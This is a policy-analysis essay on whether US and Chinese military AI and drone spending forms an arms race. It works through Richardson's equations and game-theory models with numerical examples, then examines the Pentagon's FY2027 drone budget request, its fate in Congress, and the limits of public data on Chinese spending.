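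At a March 2026 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), the chairman, Roger Wicker, also gave an industrial reason, saying that American leadership in drone production mattered for both readiness and "our future prosperity". Rivalry between the services is harder to find in public texts, but Hicks and Sherman hint at it in their account of the first Replicator meeting, where one service wanted a definition of "attritable" that would not conflict with its other modernisation plans.

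Their history has the weaknesses of a memoir, since the two of them ran the programme, wrote about it nearly three years later, and had good reason to present its motives as sound. But several details, including the Trojan Horse and the budget calendar, are slightly awkward for them, which makes those details more believable.

Nothing comparable exists for China. Researchers at a military academy may write about American AI because they fear it, because the subject attracts funding, or because the leadership has signalled an interest. Some may expect foreigners to read their work. Even if a hundred studies raised the same worry, that would not establish what Xi believes, whether the researchers reached it independently or the topic was simply fashionable.

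The motives predict different behaviour. If Chinese military spending slowed, an official who mainly feared China should want fewer drones, while one who mainly wanted a domestic drone industry would keep ordering them. Both could give the same public reasons until then, so telling the motives apart requires a record of how each state's spending changed when its rival's did.

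## Mathematical models of two rivals' spending

Comparing two states' budgets is of little use without some idea of how they would change if one state were matching the other. Researchers have mostly used two kinds of model to work this out. In the first, which dates from the First World War, each state's arms rise or fall almost automatically in response to its rival's. In the second, which comes from game theory, each state considers what its rival will do when choosing whether to arm.

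### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson was a Quaker physicist who also made major contributions to the mathematics of weather. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, recounts that he began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. The best known of them describe two hostile states or alliances. Simplified to yearly steps, each side's arms change like this:

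Change in own arms = *k* × rival's arms − *a* × own arms + *g*

The constant *k* measures how strongly a side reacts to its rival's arms, and *a* measures how much the cost and fatigue of its own arms hold it back. The grievance *g* is a standing resentment unrelated to arms, and it is negative when a side is content. Richardson let all three constants differ between the two sides. In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, Richardson (1951) warned readers not to take the result too literally, calling it a "caricature" of how large groups behave.

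Suppose both sides start at 5 (say, $5 billion a year), with *a* = 0.4 and *g* = 1. If *k* = 0.3, each side adds 1.5 because of its rival, subtracts 2 because of cost and adds 1 for the grievance, so it ends the year at 5.5. Spending then rises to 5.95 in the second year and 6.36 in the third. Each increase is a tenth smaller than the last, and both sides approach 10, where the subtraction for cost equals the two additions. If *k* = 0.5, spending rises to 6.5, 8.15 and 9.97 over the three years. Each increase is a tenth larger than the last, so spending grows without limit.

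In general, the race settles if the product of the two sides' values of *a* exceeds the product of their values of *k*, so one calm state can steady both. If one side has a *k* of 0.1 and the other 0.7, the product is 0.07, below the 0.16 for the two values of *a*. The calm side then ends up at about 5.6 and its rival at about 12.2. The equations do not cover whether the calm side can tolerate having less than half its rival's arms.

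The table continues the example and adds a case with a strong reaction but no grievance.

| Year | *k* = 0.3, *g* = 1 | *k* = 0.5, *g* = 1 | *k* = 0.5, *g* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 5.95 | 8.15 | 6.05 |
| 3 | 6.36 | 9.97 | 6.66 |
| 10 | 8.26 | 28.9 | 13.0 |
| 20 | 9.39 | 90.9 | 33.6 |

All three columns look like an arms race for the first three years, but spending levels off only in the first. An official with three years of figures cannot easily tell whether the race will level off or keep accelerating, because early growth can be almost the same in both cases. Spending with *k* = 0.3 and a grievance is identical after one year to spending with *k* = 0.5 and no grievance, and the two still differ by less than 5 per cent after three years. Smith notes that estimates of this kind can depend heavily on the exchange rate used to compare two countries'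 budgets, and a different rate could easily hide a gap that small.

The figures are just as poor a guide to intentions. Suppose both sides are content, with *g* = −0.5, and *k* is 0.5. Their arms shrink if they start at 4 but grow without limit if they start at 6, even though neither side wants anything from the other. Richardson suspected that people often mistake this kind of defensiveness for aggression, according to *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes that quotes his main book at length. He was no more optimistic about disarmament on its own. If both sides scrapped all their arms but kept a grievance of 1, each would have arms of 1 again a year later.

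Richardson tested the equations on the years before 1914. France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary together spent £199 million on defence in 1909 and £289 million in 1913. He assumed that the two alliances had the same constants, added their equations together, and plotted each year's increase in total spending against the total. The four points lay close to a straight line with a slope of 0.73, which implied that *k* was larger than *a* and that the race would not settle. The line also implied that spending would have stayed level at a total of about £195 million. Richardson interpreted this as the amount of defence spending that goodwill between the alliances would have offset. By then he had redefined arms as threats minus cooperation, and he counted trade, travel and correspondence as cooperation (Richardson, 1938, *The Arms Race of 1909–13*).

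Four data points are very few, and adding the alliances together removes the evidence of who reacted to whom. If each alliance had raised its budget in proportion to its own past spending and ignored the other, the total could have followed the same line. Smith points out that domestic pressures, or a shared fear of a third country, can produce the same exponential growth as mutual reaction. The separate budgets also rose less steadily than the total. German spending barely changed between 1909 and 1911, while French and Russian spending rose by £12.5 million. German spending then jumped by £27 million in 1913, which could have been a late reaction or a decision made for other reasons. Later statistical tests of the model have found only limited evidence of a stable relationship.

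Richardson also considered a version in which each side reacts to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, which governments often talk about closing. In this version, arms levels always settle. In the example, two sides at 5 have no gap to close, so cost pulls both down towards 2.5. Since arms races do happen, Richardson concluded that this sort of rivalry could not be the whole explanation.

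The result changes if each side wants to be ahead. Suppose each aims for twice its rival's arms and closes half the distance to that target every year, with *a* and *g* as before. Spending then goes to 6.5, 8.15 and 9.97, as in the second column of the table. Unlike parity, superiority is a goal that two rivals cannot both reach. Some governments have pursued it anyway. Before the First World War, British policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, and Hegseth's AI strategy memo aims to extend an American lead. A programme presented as catching up is therefore less likely to contribute to an endless race than one meant to stay in front, at least if officials stop once they have caught up.

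According to Smith, Richardson described the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Officials who do stop to think may expect their rival to respond, and so spend less.

### Restraint as a repeated game

Game theorists usually represent this choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, but if both arm, both are worse off than if neither had. The table gives one state's payoffs, and its rival's are symmetric.

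| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 3 | 1 |
| State arms | 4 | 2 |

Arming raises the state's payoff from 3 to 4 if the rival shows restraint, and from 1 to 2 if the rival arms. Both therefore arm and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 by showing restraint. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that arming is the only rational choice if the two sides play once, but not if they play repeatedly with no fixed end.

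Suppose that each period is a year, that each side restrains as long as the other does, and that one act of cheating ends restraint for good. Let *w* be the weight a state gives to next year compared with this one. Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, or 3/(1 − *w*). Cheating brings 4 this year and 2 in every later year, or 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good if *w* is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or 0.5, so a state that cares less than half as much about next year as about this one will cheat.

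Hidden software makes restraint harder to sustain. If a government cheats unseen for two years, it gets the payoff of 4 twice before its rival responds. The condition becomes *w*² ≥ 0.5, so the weight must be at least 0.71, or about 0.84 if the cheating stays hidden for four years. An update that lets a drone choose its own targets could plausibly stay secret that long. But a government can't deter anyone with a capability it hides, so the payoff from secret arming may be lower than 4.

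A rough calculation shows how short time horizons and concealment can together undermine restraint. Suppose an official cares only about what happens while in office and has the same chance of leaving every year. American defence secretaries have served about two years and nine months on average, which implies a 36 per cent chance of leaving each year and so a weight of 0.64 on the following year. That is enough to sustain restraint if cheating is detected at once, but not if it stays hidden for two years. British defence secretaries have recently averaged about two years, which gives a weight of 0.5, the minimum needed even when cheating is detected at once. These weights are probably too low, because most officials do care what happens after they leave, and presidents and legislatures also influence the decision. However, restraint requires both governments to be patient enough, so a patient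 government in Beijing would not be sufficient if Washington were impatient.

A planning horizon that moves forward each year works differently from a contest with a known end. An official who counts the next three years equally and ignores everything later values restraint at 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 and visible cheating at 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so the official restrains. If cheating stays hidden for two years, it is worth 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, and the official cheats. With a two-year horizon, restraint and visible cheating are both worth 6, so any small extra temptation would end restraint.

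Now suppose both sides know that the contest will end after the third year. In that year, neither can lose its rival's future restraint by arming, so both arm. Since they will arm in the third year anyway, neither gains by holding back in the second, and they arm then too. The same reasoning applies to the first year, so both arm from the start. Treating 2027 as the year in which a war over Taiwan will be decided has a somewhat similar effect, because restraint in 2026 then seems to bring no later benefit. But the United States and China will still face each other in 2028, whatever happens to their programmes, so a programme deadline undermines restraint in this way only if officials mistake it for the end of the rivalry.

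Ending restraint for good is also an extreme punishment. If the rival instead arms for two years after detecting cheating and then returns to restraint, the weight has to be at least 0.62 rather than 0.5, even when the rival detects cheating immediately. A milder response deters cheating less, but it does less damage after a false alarm. False alarms matter a great deal here because an outsider could mistake a harmless software update for a new weapon.

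Jervis suggests two remedies that fit the arithmetic. Inspection shortens the time that cheating stays hidden. Breaking a large bargain into smaller ones reduces what a state can gain by cheating on any one. If the payoff from arming alone were 3.5 instead of 4, for example, the required weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.33. Two states could begin with a one-year limit on one type of drone and extend it only if both complied.

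### When both would rather not arm

The payoff for restraining alone (1) does not appear in any of these thresholds. The calculations assume that each side starts out confident that the other will restrain, whereas Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. He illustrates this fear with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

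In the stag hunt, both sides prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, so a state that is sure its rival will hold back has no reason to arm. For example, mutual restraint might be worth 4, arming alone 3, mutual arming 2 and holding back alone 1. If the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint has an expected value of 1 + 3*p* and arming 2 + *p*, so it holds back when *p* is at least 0.5. The state must be more confident if holding back alone would be worse. If that outcome is a disaster worth −5, the state needs to be about 88 per cent sure that its rival will hold back.

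The worry about China's nuclear missiles resembles this second, disastrous version. A state that might lose its whole deterrent would need to be very confident before it held back, even if it wanted no advantage, while a state that could survive being cheated can wait and see. Jervis writes that states of the second kind "need not match, or more than match, any others' arms in peacetime". His example is the American debate about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, and supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

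In a stag hunt, reassurance through hotlines, inspections and visible self-restraint may be enough, even without a threat of punishment, but in a prisoner's dilemma a reassured rival is easier to exploit. Which game applies depends on whether each government would still arm if it were certain that the other would not. Bessent's remark that the United States "must stay ahead" suggests that it would arm regardless. The Chinese studies sound more like fear of being caught unprepared, though a government that wanted superiority could also claim to be afraid. Even a sincere promise may not last because, as Jervis notes, leaders cannot bind their successors.

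Officials sometimes do not consider mutual restraint at all. Jervis reproduces a British army memo from 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both built, but not if neither did, and it favoured building. Hegseth's AI memo also leaves out mutual restraint.

If mutual arming is the worst outcome, perhaps because it makes an accidental war likely, the game is known as chicken. A state that expects its rival to arm does better by holding back than by matching the build-up, because being exploited is less bad than mutual arming. Each side therefore has a reason to convince the other that it will never back down, and a government that admitted it would be better off holding back would invite exploitation.

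### Arming as a rational choice

Arming is the best choice available to some states, although both kinds of model can make it look like a trap. Charles Glaser, an American political scientist, has developed this argument most fully. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), he asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself in its situation. If it is, the state is right to arm, even if arming leads to war, because its other options were worse. A build-up that suits the situation badly makes the state less safe. Glaser considers these "suboptimal" races the dangerous ones because they make war unnecessarily likely.

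Glaser, in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), groups what a state should consider into motives, material conditions, and information. Its motives are whether it wants only security or also wants to expand. Material conditions are its power compared with its rival's and how easy attacking is compared with defending. Information is mainly what it knows about the rival's motives. A state that wants only security therefore has the best case for arming when its rival is probably "greedy", attacking is easy, and the state has the resources to keep up. The case is weak when the rival is probably just insecure, when distance or nuclear weapons already protect the state, or when a richer rival can outspend it.

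*Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) explains that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but that an insecure state raises the security dilemma. A simple example shows how a government might act when it is unsure which kind of rival it faces. Suppose arming costs 1, prevents a loss of 10 if the rival is greedy, and does harm worth 2 if the rival is merely insecure and becomes frightened. Arming is worthwhile if the chance that the rival is greedy exceeds 25 per cent. If the state can buy equally effective defences that do not frighten anyone, such as shelters or short-range interceptors, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. A government that puts the chance at 15 per cent should therefore buy interceptors but not weapons that would frighten an insecure rival, such as long-range drones.

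Glaser thinks states have got this wrong on important occasions. In a 2011 article in GW Research, a university magazine, he named three races that left a state less secure than the alternatives would have: Germany's naval race with Britain at the start of the 20th century, Japan's with the United States from the 1930s, and the American decision to build missiles with multiple warheads from the 1970s. He was fairly optimistic about the United States and China. He argued that the Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons gave both a large defensive advantage, so both could protect their vital interests as China grew. He saw Taiwan as the most dangerous issue and warned Americans against overreacting to China's military growth.

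Part of that optimism is now outdated. In 2011, Glaser could still describe political relations between the United States and China as relatively good. The ocean also protects California much better than it protects Taiwan. If AI made it possible to find hidden missiles, nuclear weapons would give China less protection than he assumed. His theory can accommodate these points because it allows for changes in technology and information, so the policy it supports could change from restraint in one decade to arming in the next.

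*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose their arms and whether to attack. In the model, states do best when defence has a large advantage, since a few weapons are then enough to keep the peace. As attacking gets easier, their welfare falls and then partly recovers. This challenges the view, held by many scholars, that states are worse off the easier it is to attack. If the model is right, a technology that only moderately favours attack could be worse for states than one that strongly favours it.

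A practical objection to Glaser's theory is that it leaves the hardest part, judging the rival's motives, to the person using it. Glaser observes that American hawks and doves disagreed about Soviet motives throughout the Cold War, and today's debate about China is similar. An official already convinced that China is greedy can use the theory to justify almost any build-up. But unlike the argument for matching, the theory still requires a reason to think that the particular purchase will improve security once the rival has responded.

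### What the models leave out

All of these models treat a state as a single actor, which Glaser admits is inaccurate. Smith quotes the peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, who considered the idea of action and reaction "at least highly dubious, if not completely false" and thought national armaments policies mostly followed internal needs. Hicks's wish to reform how the Pentagon buys weapons, for example, has no obvious place in Richardson's equation. An analyst could add it to *g*, but then *g* would no longer measure a grievance against China.

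The constant *a* is just as ambiguous. Smith lists three possible meanings: fatigue from high spending, how quickly a state moves towards the spending level it wants, or bureaucratic inertia. The equation is the same in each case, but the policy implications differ. If *a* reflects fatigue, a recession might slow the race. If it reflects inertia, rules that allow quicker purchasing might speed up the race even if neither state becomes more afraid.

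A third state can also change the outcome. In the example with *k* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.4, the spending of any two rivals eventually settles. If a third state with the same constants joins and each reacts to both of the others, each state's spending rises from 5 to 7, then 9.4, then 12.3, and never settles. China has to consider India as well as the United States, and American officials cite Russia as well as China. In a record of only two budgets, a state could seem to overreact to one rival when it was responding to two.

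The models also leave out uncertainty about how well weapons work. If a rival's drones work badly, a state that matches its budget is responding to a larger threat than it faces. Richardson's equations and the games described here do not include a state's choice of how carefully to test what it buys, though other models do.

Finally, a state may respond with something quite different. Smith mentions the long contest between castle designers and the makers of siege equipment, in which neither side copied the other. He also cites work by Brito and Intriligator on technologies that become more efficient with scale. These strengthen whoever already leads, which gives weaker states a reason to look for another kind of weapon. Software may be such a technology, since copying a finished program costs almost nothing. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models unlike rivals in cybersecurity, where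 spending on defence can give attackers more reason to invest in AI. Such responses can be almost invisible in budget data. If one state spends $1 billion on drones and its rival spends $100 million on jammers that stop them, the budgets show a reaction of only 10 cents on the dollar, even though the jammers have cancelled out the whole purchase.

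## What budgets and contracts show about matching

If the United States were matching China's spending on military AI, American budgets should rise after Chinese ones do, by amounts that depend on the Chinese increase. Checking this requires figures for each country that count the same things every year. The American figures are public, but the Pentagon regrouped them between fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2027. For China, no reliable public total exists for even one year.

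### The American request

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for more than $74 billion for drones and defences against them. According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), $53.6 billion of this was a "multi-year investment" in five areas. The other $20.6 billion was for autonomous and remotely operated systems, including one-way attack drones, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the MQ-25 refuelling drone. The total therefore covers drones with little autonomy as well as highly autonomous ones.

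Most of the money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a small office that took over the Replicator initiative in late 2025. DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and would get $54.6 billion under the request, a rise of 24,070 per cent according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) notes that this would apparently be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. Some reports give $53.6 billion because they leave out $1 billion that the Pentagon put in its regular budget. The $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a special budget bill that can pass the Senate by a simple majority.

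ExecutiveGov gives this breakdown of the $53.6 billion:

| Purpose | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 | 32% |
| Counter-drone systems | 14.4 | 27% |
| Contested logistics | 13.5 | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | 8% |
| Institutions and personnel | 4.3 | 8% |

Over a quarter of the money is for defenses against drones, which respond to a rival's weapons without copying them. Another quarter is for contested logistics, or supplying forces while an enemy attacks the supply lines. Only $4.5 billion is specifically for making autonomous machines work together, though many of the drones in the first row would also have some autonomy.

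Counting the whole $53.6 billion as military AI therefore includes a good deal of supply and staffing. It also leaves out $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, which the administration requested in the same reconciliation package but separately from the drone money, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

### How large the increase would be

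The 24,070 per cent increase for DAWG comes from comparing a single office's budget with a request for an entire field. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new request "consolidates" oversight and covers "all unmanned efforts", from procurement to maintenance and training. In fiscal 2026, other parts of the Pentagon held nearly all of the drone money.

This regrouping explains the percentage better than the dollar amount. If the Pentagon had only moved existing drone work into DAWG, drone money elsewhere would have fallen by about as much as DAWG's rose. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports that the Pentagon sought $16.5 billion in fiscal 2026, with $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone work. For fiscal 2027, it sought about $20 billion for such work outside DAWG. Most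 of DAWG's $54.6 billion would therefore be new money for drones, or money for things like logistics that the earlier total may not have included.

The wider total gives a more sensible growth rate, but that rate still depends on the starting point. ExecutiveGov's *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon* describes the $74 billion as triple the fiscal 2026 level, which would have been about $25 billion. The two starting points may differ because one is a request and the other includes money that Congress added, or because they cover different programmes.

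| Comparison | Fiscal 2026, $ billion | Fiscal 2027 request, $ billion | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWG alone | 0.23 | 54.6 | 242 |
| All drone and counter-drone money, from the 2026 request | 16.5 | 74.2 | 4.5 |
| The same, from the level implied by "tripling" | about 25 | 74.2 | 3 |
| The same as the second row, with the $53.6 billion spread over five years | 16.5 | 31.3 | 1.9 |

The last row spreads DAWG's money evenly over five years because DAWG would have up to that long to spend it. It could spend everything within two years, which would make the multiple 2.9. The even spread probably understates the early growth, since the official told Task & Purpose that buying would be heaviest at first and then slow down to keep factories open without overproducing. The comparison is also a little unfair because the Pentagon normally takes more than a year to spend ordinary procurement money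 too. Even on the most cautious count, the request would roughly double annual drone spending.

It is less clear that China caused the increase. Donald Trump announced on 7 January 2026 that the 2027 military budget should be $1.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion, more than three months before the Pentagon published its detailed plans. He cited "very troubled and dangerous times", and the round number suggests that officials started from a total rather than from estimates of a rival's programmes. They may still have chosen drones because of China, but when DefenseScoop asked about the drone money in April, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, pointed to Ukraine. A budget document quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *FY27 Budget Maps Out Plans for Federal IT Modernization* mentions cheap drones from "near-peer competitors, rogue states and non-state actors", which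 is not limited to China.

### What Congress did with the request

The administration split its request for fiscal 2027 drone money into two parts. They fared very differently, but by early December 2026 Congress had approved no money for either.

The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) notes that the Pentagon requested nearly all the money for its drone initiative through reconciliation. According to Breaking Defense, Jules Hurst, the official acting as Pentagon comptroller, said they chose reconciliation because it allows more flexibility about when to commit the money and suits both one-time increases and fast-changing technology. But the choice left 98 per cent of DAWG's money dependent on a bill that might never pass, which is odd if officials thought a rival was about to gain a decisive lead. They did have a recent precedent, since Congress had passed a reconciliation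 law with about $152 billion for defence the year before.

This time the bill met resistance within Trump's own party. *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026) reports that in July the House adopted a $95 billion framework by a two-vote margin. It included only $60 billion for defence, while the White House wanted $350 billion. The Senate did not vote on a framework before the November midterm elections, in which the Republicans lost control of Congress, effective in January.

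House Republicans told Santaliz (2026), in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*, that a last attempt by Senate Republicans to pass the $350 billion was "dead on arrival" in the House without matching spending cuts. The Senate majority leader still called reconciliation an option. On 2 December Trump insisted that his request "cannot be cut", but Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* describes the bill as apparently at a dead end.

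The regular spending bill includes much less for drones. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for DAWG and $1.4 billion for a counter-drone task force, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The committee called the plan to rely on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". In November the Republican majority on the Senate Appropriations Committee published a draft with more money for drones. The committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for the same task force.

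| Step | Money for DAWG | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 budget | $225.9 million | Approved |
| Fiscal 2027 request, regular budget | $1 billion | Awaiting a final bill |
| Fiscal 2027 request, reconciliation | $53.6 billion | Close to dead |
| House committee bill | $1 billion | Not enacted |
| Senate committee draft | An additional $3 billion | Not enacted |

If the Senate's $3 billion comes on top of the requested $1 billion, DAWG would get about $4 billion. That is 7 per cent of the total request but almost 18 times what it received the year before. A reader who saw only the first comparison could conclude that Congress had cut the programme severely, while a reader who saw only the second could conclude that Congress was expanding it rapidly.

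The Senate draft also suggests that legislators considered current munitions shortages more urgent than drones for a future war. It moves nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the regular budget. The Pentagon had asked for $43.4 billion through reconciliation to start multi-year munitions contracts, and the draft includes $40.6 billion, or 93 per cent. DAWG gets an additional $3 billion, less than 6 per cent of what it had sought through reconciliation. One likely reason is the war with Iran, which had used up large stocks of munitions. The senators may also have agreed with Hurst that drones change too quickly for steady annual purchases, though their committee argues that drones, like munitions, need steady funding.

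Even the smaller sums may arrive late. The current stopgap bill expires on 11 December, and Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* predicted that Congress would write another. Until a full spending bill passes, stopgap funding could limit DAWG to a rate based on last year's $225.9 million. The senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel expected the final defence total to be closer to $1 trillion than $1.5 trillion, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. The separate defence policy bill was also unfinished, and Defense Daily reported that support in the bill for AUTOWARCOM, the planned autonomous warfare command, was doubtful.

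ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep funding drones if Congress rejected the reconciliation money. Such a trade would be better evidence of commitment than the original request, because an official risks much less political opposition by asking for extra money than by cancelling a fighter or a ship. Anyone who compared only total budgets would miss the trade.

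### From approval to spending

Congressional approval allows the Pentagon to sign contracts. Money is "obligated" once officials commit it to a contract, and companies receive the cash later as they do the work. The Senate committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had obligated only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. Representative Betty McCollum, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Congress Questions Pentagon Spending*, said the Pentagon had taken ten months just to explain how it would use the money. An analyst who counted all $152 billion as spending in the year it passed would have put much of it in the wrong year.

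Tracing the money to a type of weapon is harder still. The Congressional Research Service explains that the 2025 law funded both broad purposes and specific weapons, without the usual statement linking each provision to a budget line. The Pentagon also requested DAWG's $54.6 billion as research and development money, although it plans to buy a lot of equipment with it. A count of drone purchases based only on procurement accounts would miss that equipment.

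Even the line items can mislead. For fiscal 2027 the White House asked for $7 billion in the regular budget for 32 F-35 fighters and another $10 billion through reconciliation for 53 more. The Cipher Brief reports that the House committee found the $7 billion would buy only six aircraft. White House budget officials had subtracted from the regular budget all the savings they assumed from a multi-year contract, which they had not yet asked Congress to authorise. Legislators with access to Pentagon staff had to correct the count for a highly visible aircraft, so outsiders should be cautious about counts of small drones.

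Budget categories also make drone spending hard to total. A one-way attack drone and a cheap cruise missile do much the same job, but budget documents often list them separately. The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) includes $836 million for low-cost munitions from new suppliers. An analyst could reasonably add that money to the drone total or leave it out, but can't add spending on secret programmes.

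Spending is also a poor guide to quantity. The Drone Dominance Program, launched in December 2025, planned to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. The same sum would buy a few dozen large drones at $30 million each. A military that switched from large drones to small ones could spend less and still buy far more drones.

### What outsiders can learn about China

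Public figures for China are far less detailed. On 2 December Trump supported his budget request by claiming that China spends "over 4 Trillion Dollars, including Subsidies" on its military. IBTimes UK's *Marjorie Taylor Greene Pushes Back on Trump's $1.5 Trillion Military Budget* (2026) compares this with an estimate of $336 billion for 2025 from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which compiles military spending figures for most countries. Trump's figure is about 12 times that estimate and equals about a fifth of China's economic output. He did not explain which subsidies he had included. Lower Chinese wages and prices could not plausibly account for the difference.

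SIPRI estimates that the United States was already spending about three times as much as China before the 2027 request. Equal budgets therefore can't be the goal unless officials believe that China's real spending is several times higher than outside estimates. An American official could still want to match one part of China's forces, but these totals don't include a figure for China's spending on military AI. If 1 per cent of the estimated total went to AI, China would be spending about $3.4 billion on it, and at 5 per cent, about $17 billion. China would have to devote 22 per cent of its estimated military spending to drones and counter-drone systems to equal the American drone request for a single year.

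Procurement notices are more useful to a planner than a budget total because they describe actual needs and suppliers. The PLA publishes some of its tenders and contract awards, and researchers at Georgetown University have used them to study its purchases of AI. A notice can identify the unit that wants a system, what the system should do and sometimes who won the contract. A collection of notices can show whether the PLA is buying, say, software for recognising ships or for planning supplies, and whether it buys from state arms makers or private companies.

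It is hard to estimate the PLA's total AI spending from public contracts. The most sensitive contracts are the least likely to be published, and notices without a price can't be included in the total. Some systems contain only a little AI, so a $10 million contract for a command vehicle might include only $200,000 worth of relevant software. Work inside the PLA's own laboratories may never produce a contract. Officers may also call ordinary software "intelligent" because their leaders want to hear it.

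A change in the number of published contract notices also may not reflect a change in purchases. Suppose researchers find 500 notices for military AI in one year and 1,000 in the next. The PLA may have doubled its purchases, or it may have bought the same amount and published 20 per cent of its contracts instead of 10. The researchers may also have found a better search term. If the count falls, the PLA may be buying less or hiding more. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a type of purchase whose true volume they know from another source, which they seldom have for a secretive military.

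A contract is also weak evidence of delivery. Defense Daily's roundup mentions that an American start-up called Vector won an award in September to build 5,000 drones for the Pentagon, but the award doesn't show whether the drones will arrive or work. The same is true of a Chinese notice, and foreign journalists have less chance of following it up.

Comparison with other countries shows that spending is a poor measure of capability. The Pentagon's $53.6 billion request for drones would exceed the entire defence budgets of Ukraine, South Korea and Israel, according to Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations' military budgets* (2026). Yet Ukraine is one of the countries that already make tens of thousands of cheap drones a month. Spending more than Ukraine would not show whether the Pentagon had matched Ukraine's skill with drones.

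### Estimating how one budget reacts to another

With enough years of figures for two rivals, researchers can estimate a reaction function, which says how much one state's spending changes when the other's does. A simple version is

Own spending this year = *c* + *b* × own spending last year + *r* × rival's spending last year

Here *b* measures inertia, *r* measures the reaction to the rival, and *c* includes everything that stays constant. The equation is Richardson's, rearranged so that *b* equals 1 − *a* and *r* equals *k*. If *r* is clearly above zero, the state's spending tends to follow its rival's.

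Studies of earlier rivalries have often found that a state's own budget from last year predicts this year's spending better than the rival's budget does. Much of any defence budget pays for people, bases and contracts that already exist. The Senate draft for 2027 includes $202.9 billion for military pay and benefits, nearly a fifth of its total. The United States would need most of that money whatever China did.

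Rivals can still matter in the long run, although this finding is sometimes taken to mean that they hardly do. Suppose *b* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.05, and the rival permanently raises its yearly spending by $10 billion. The first state adds $0.5 billion in the first year. That increase carries over into later budgets while the rival's higher spending keeps adding to it, so the extra spending reaches $1.4 billion a year by the third year and eventually $5 billion a year. A study covering only the first two or three years would capture about a quarter of the full reaction at most.

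Researchers can just as easily see matching where there is none. If one state's budget grows by 7 per cent a year and the other's by 4 per cent, the two series will have a correlation above 0.99 over ten years, even if neither government pays any attention to the other's spending. Unexpected changes are therefore better evidence. If one state's growth jumps from 4 to 10 per cent and the rival's growth jumps soon afterwards, a reaction is more plausible, though still not certain, because a separate event, such as the war in Ukraine, could have caused both jumps.

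The equation is even harder to test for military AI. It has three unknown constants, and the American figures cover only two roughly comparable years. Four years of data would give three yearly changes, enough to solve for the constants exactly, but three constants can fit almost any three changes, so a perfect fit would not be evidence for the equation. The data for China's side of the equation are missing altogether.

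Timing also makes matching harder to detect. American officials budget for what they expect a rival to have in about two years, so their spending may rise before the rival's does. A study that tests only for later reactions would miss this or attribute the reaction to the wrong country. Governments also react to what they believe a rival spends. If Trump thinks China spends $4 trillion, an equation that uses SIPRI's figure of $336 billion to explain American spending has the wrong input, even if SIPRI is correct.

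Forecast International's *Analyzing the Final FY26 Defense Appropriations Bill* (2026) reports that Congress added $18.3 billion to the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request for weapons and research, and that lawmakers often make such additions. The money covered all kinds of weapons, but it exceeded the entire $16.5 billion that the Pentagon had sought that year for autonomy and counter-drone work. Such additions cause some of the changes in any American budget series, and they could easily hide a modest reaction to China.

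### Whether this is an arms race

Paul Scharre of CNAS argued in 2021 that military AI spending was too small and growing too slowly to count as an arms race. If neither side is spending much, rivals may still compete in AI and take risks with it, but they are not in an arms race.

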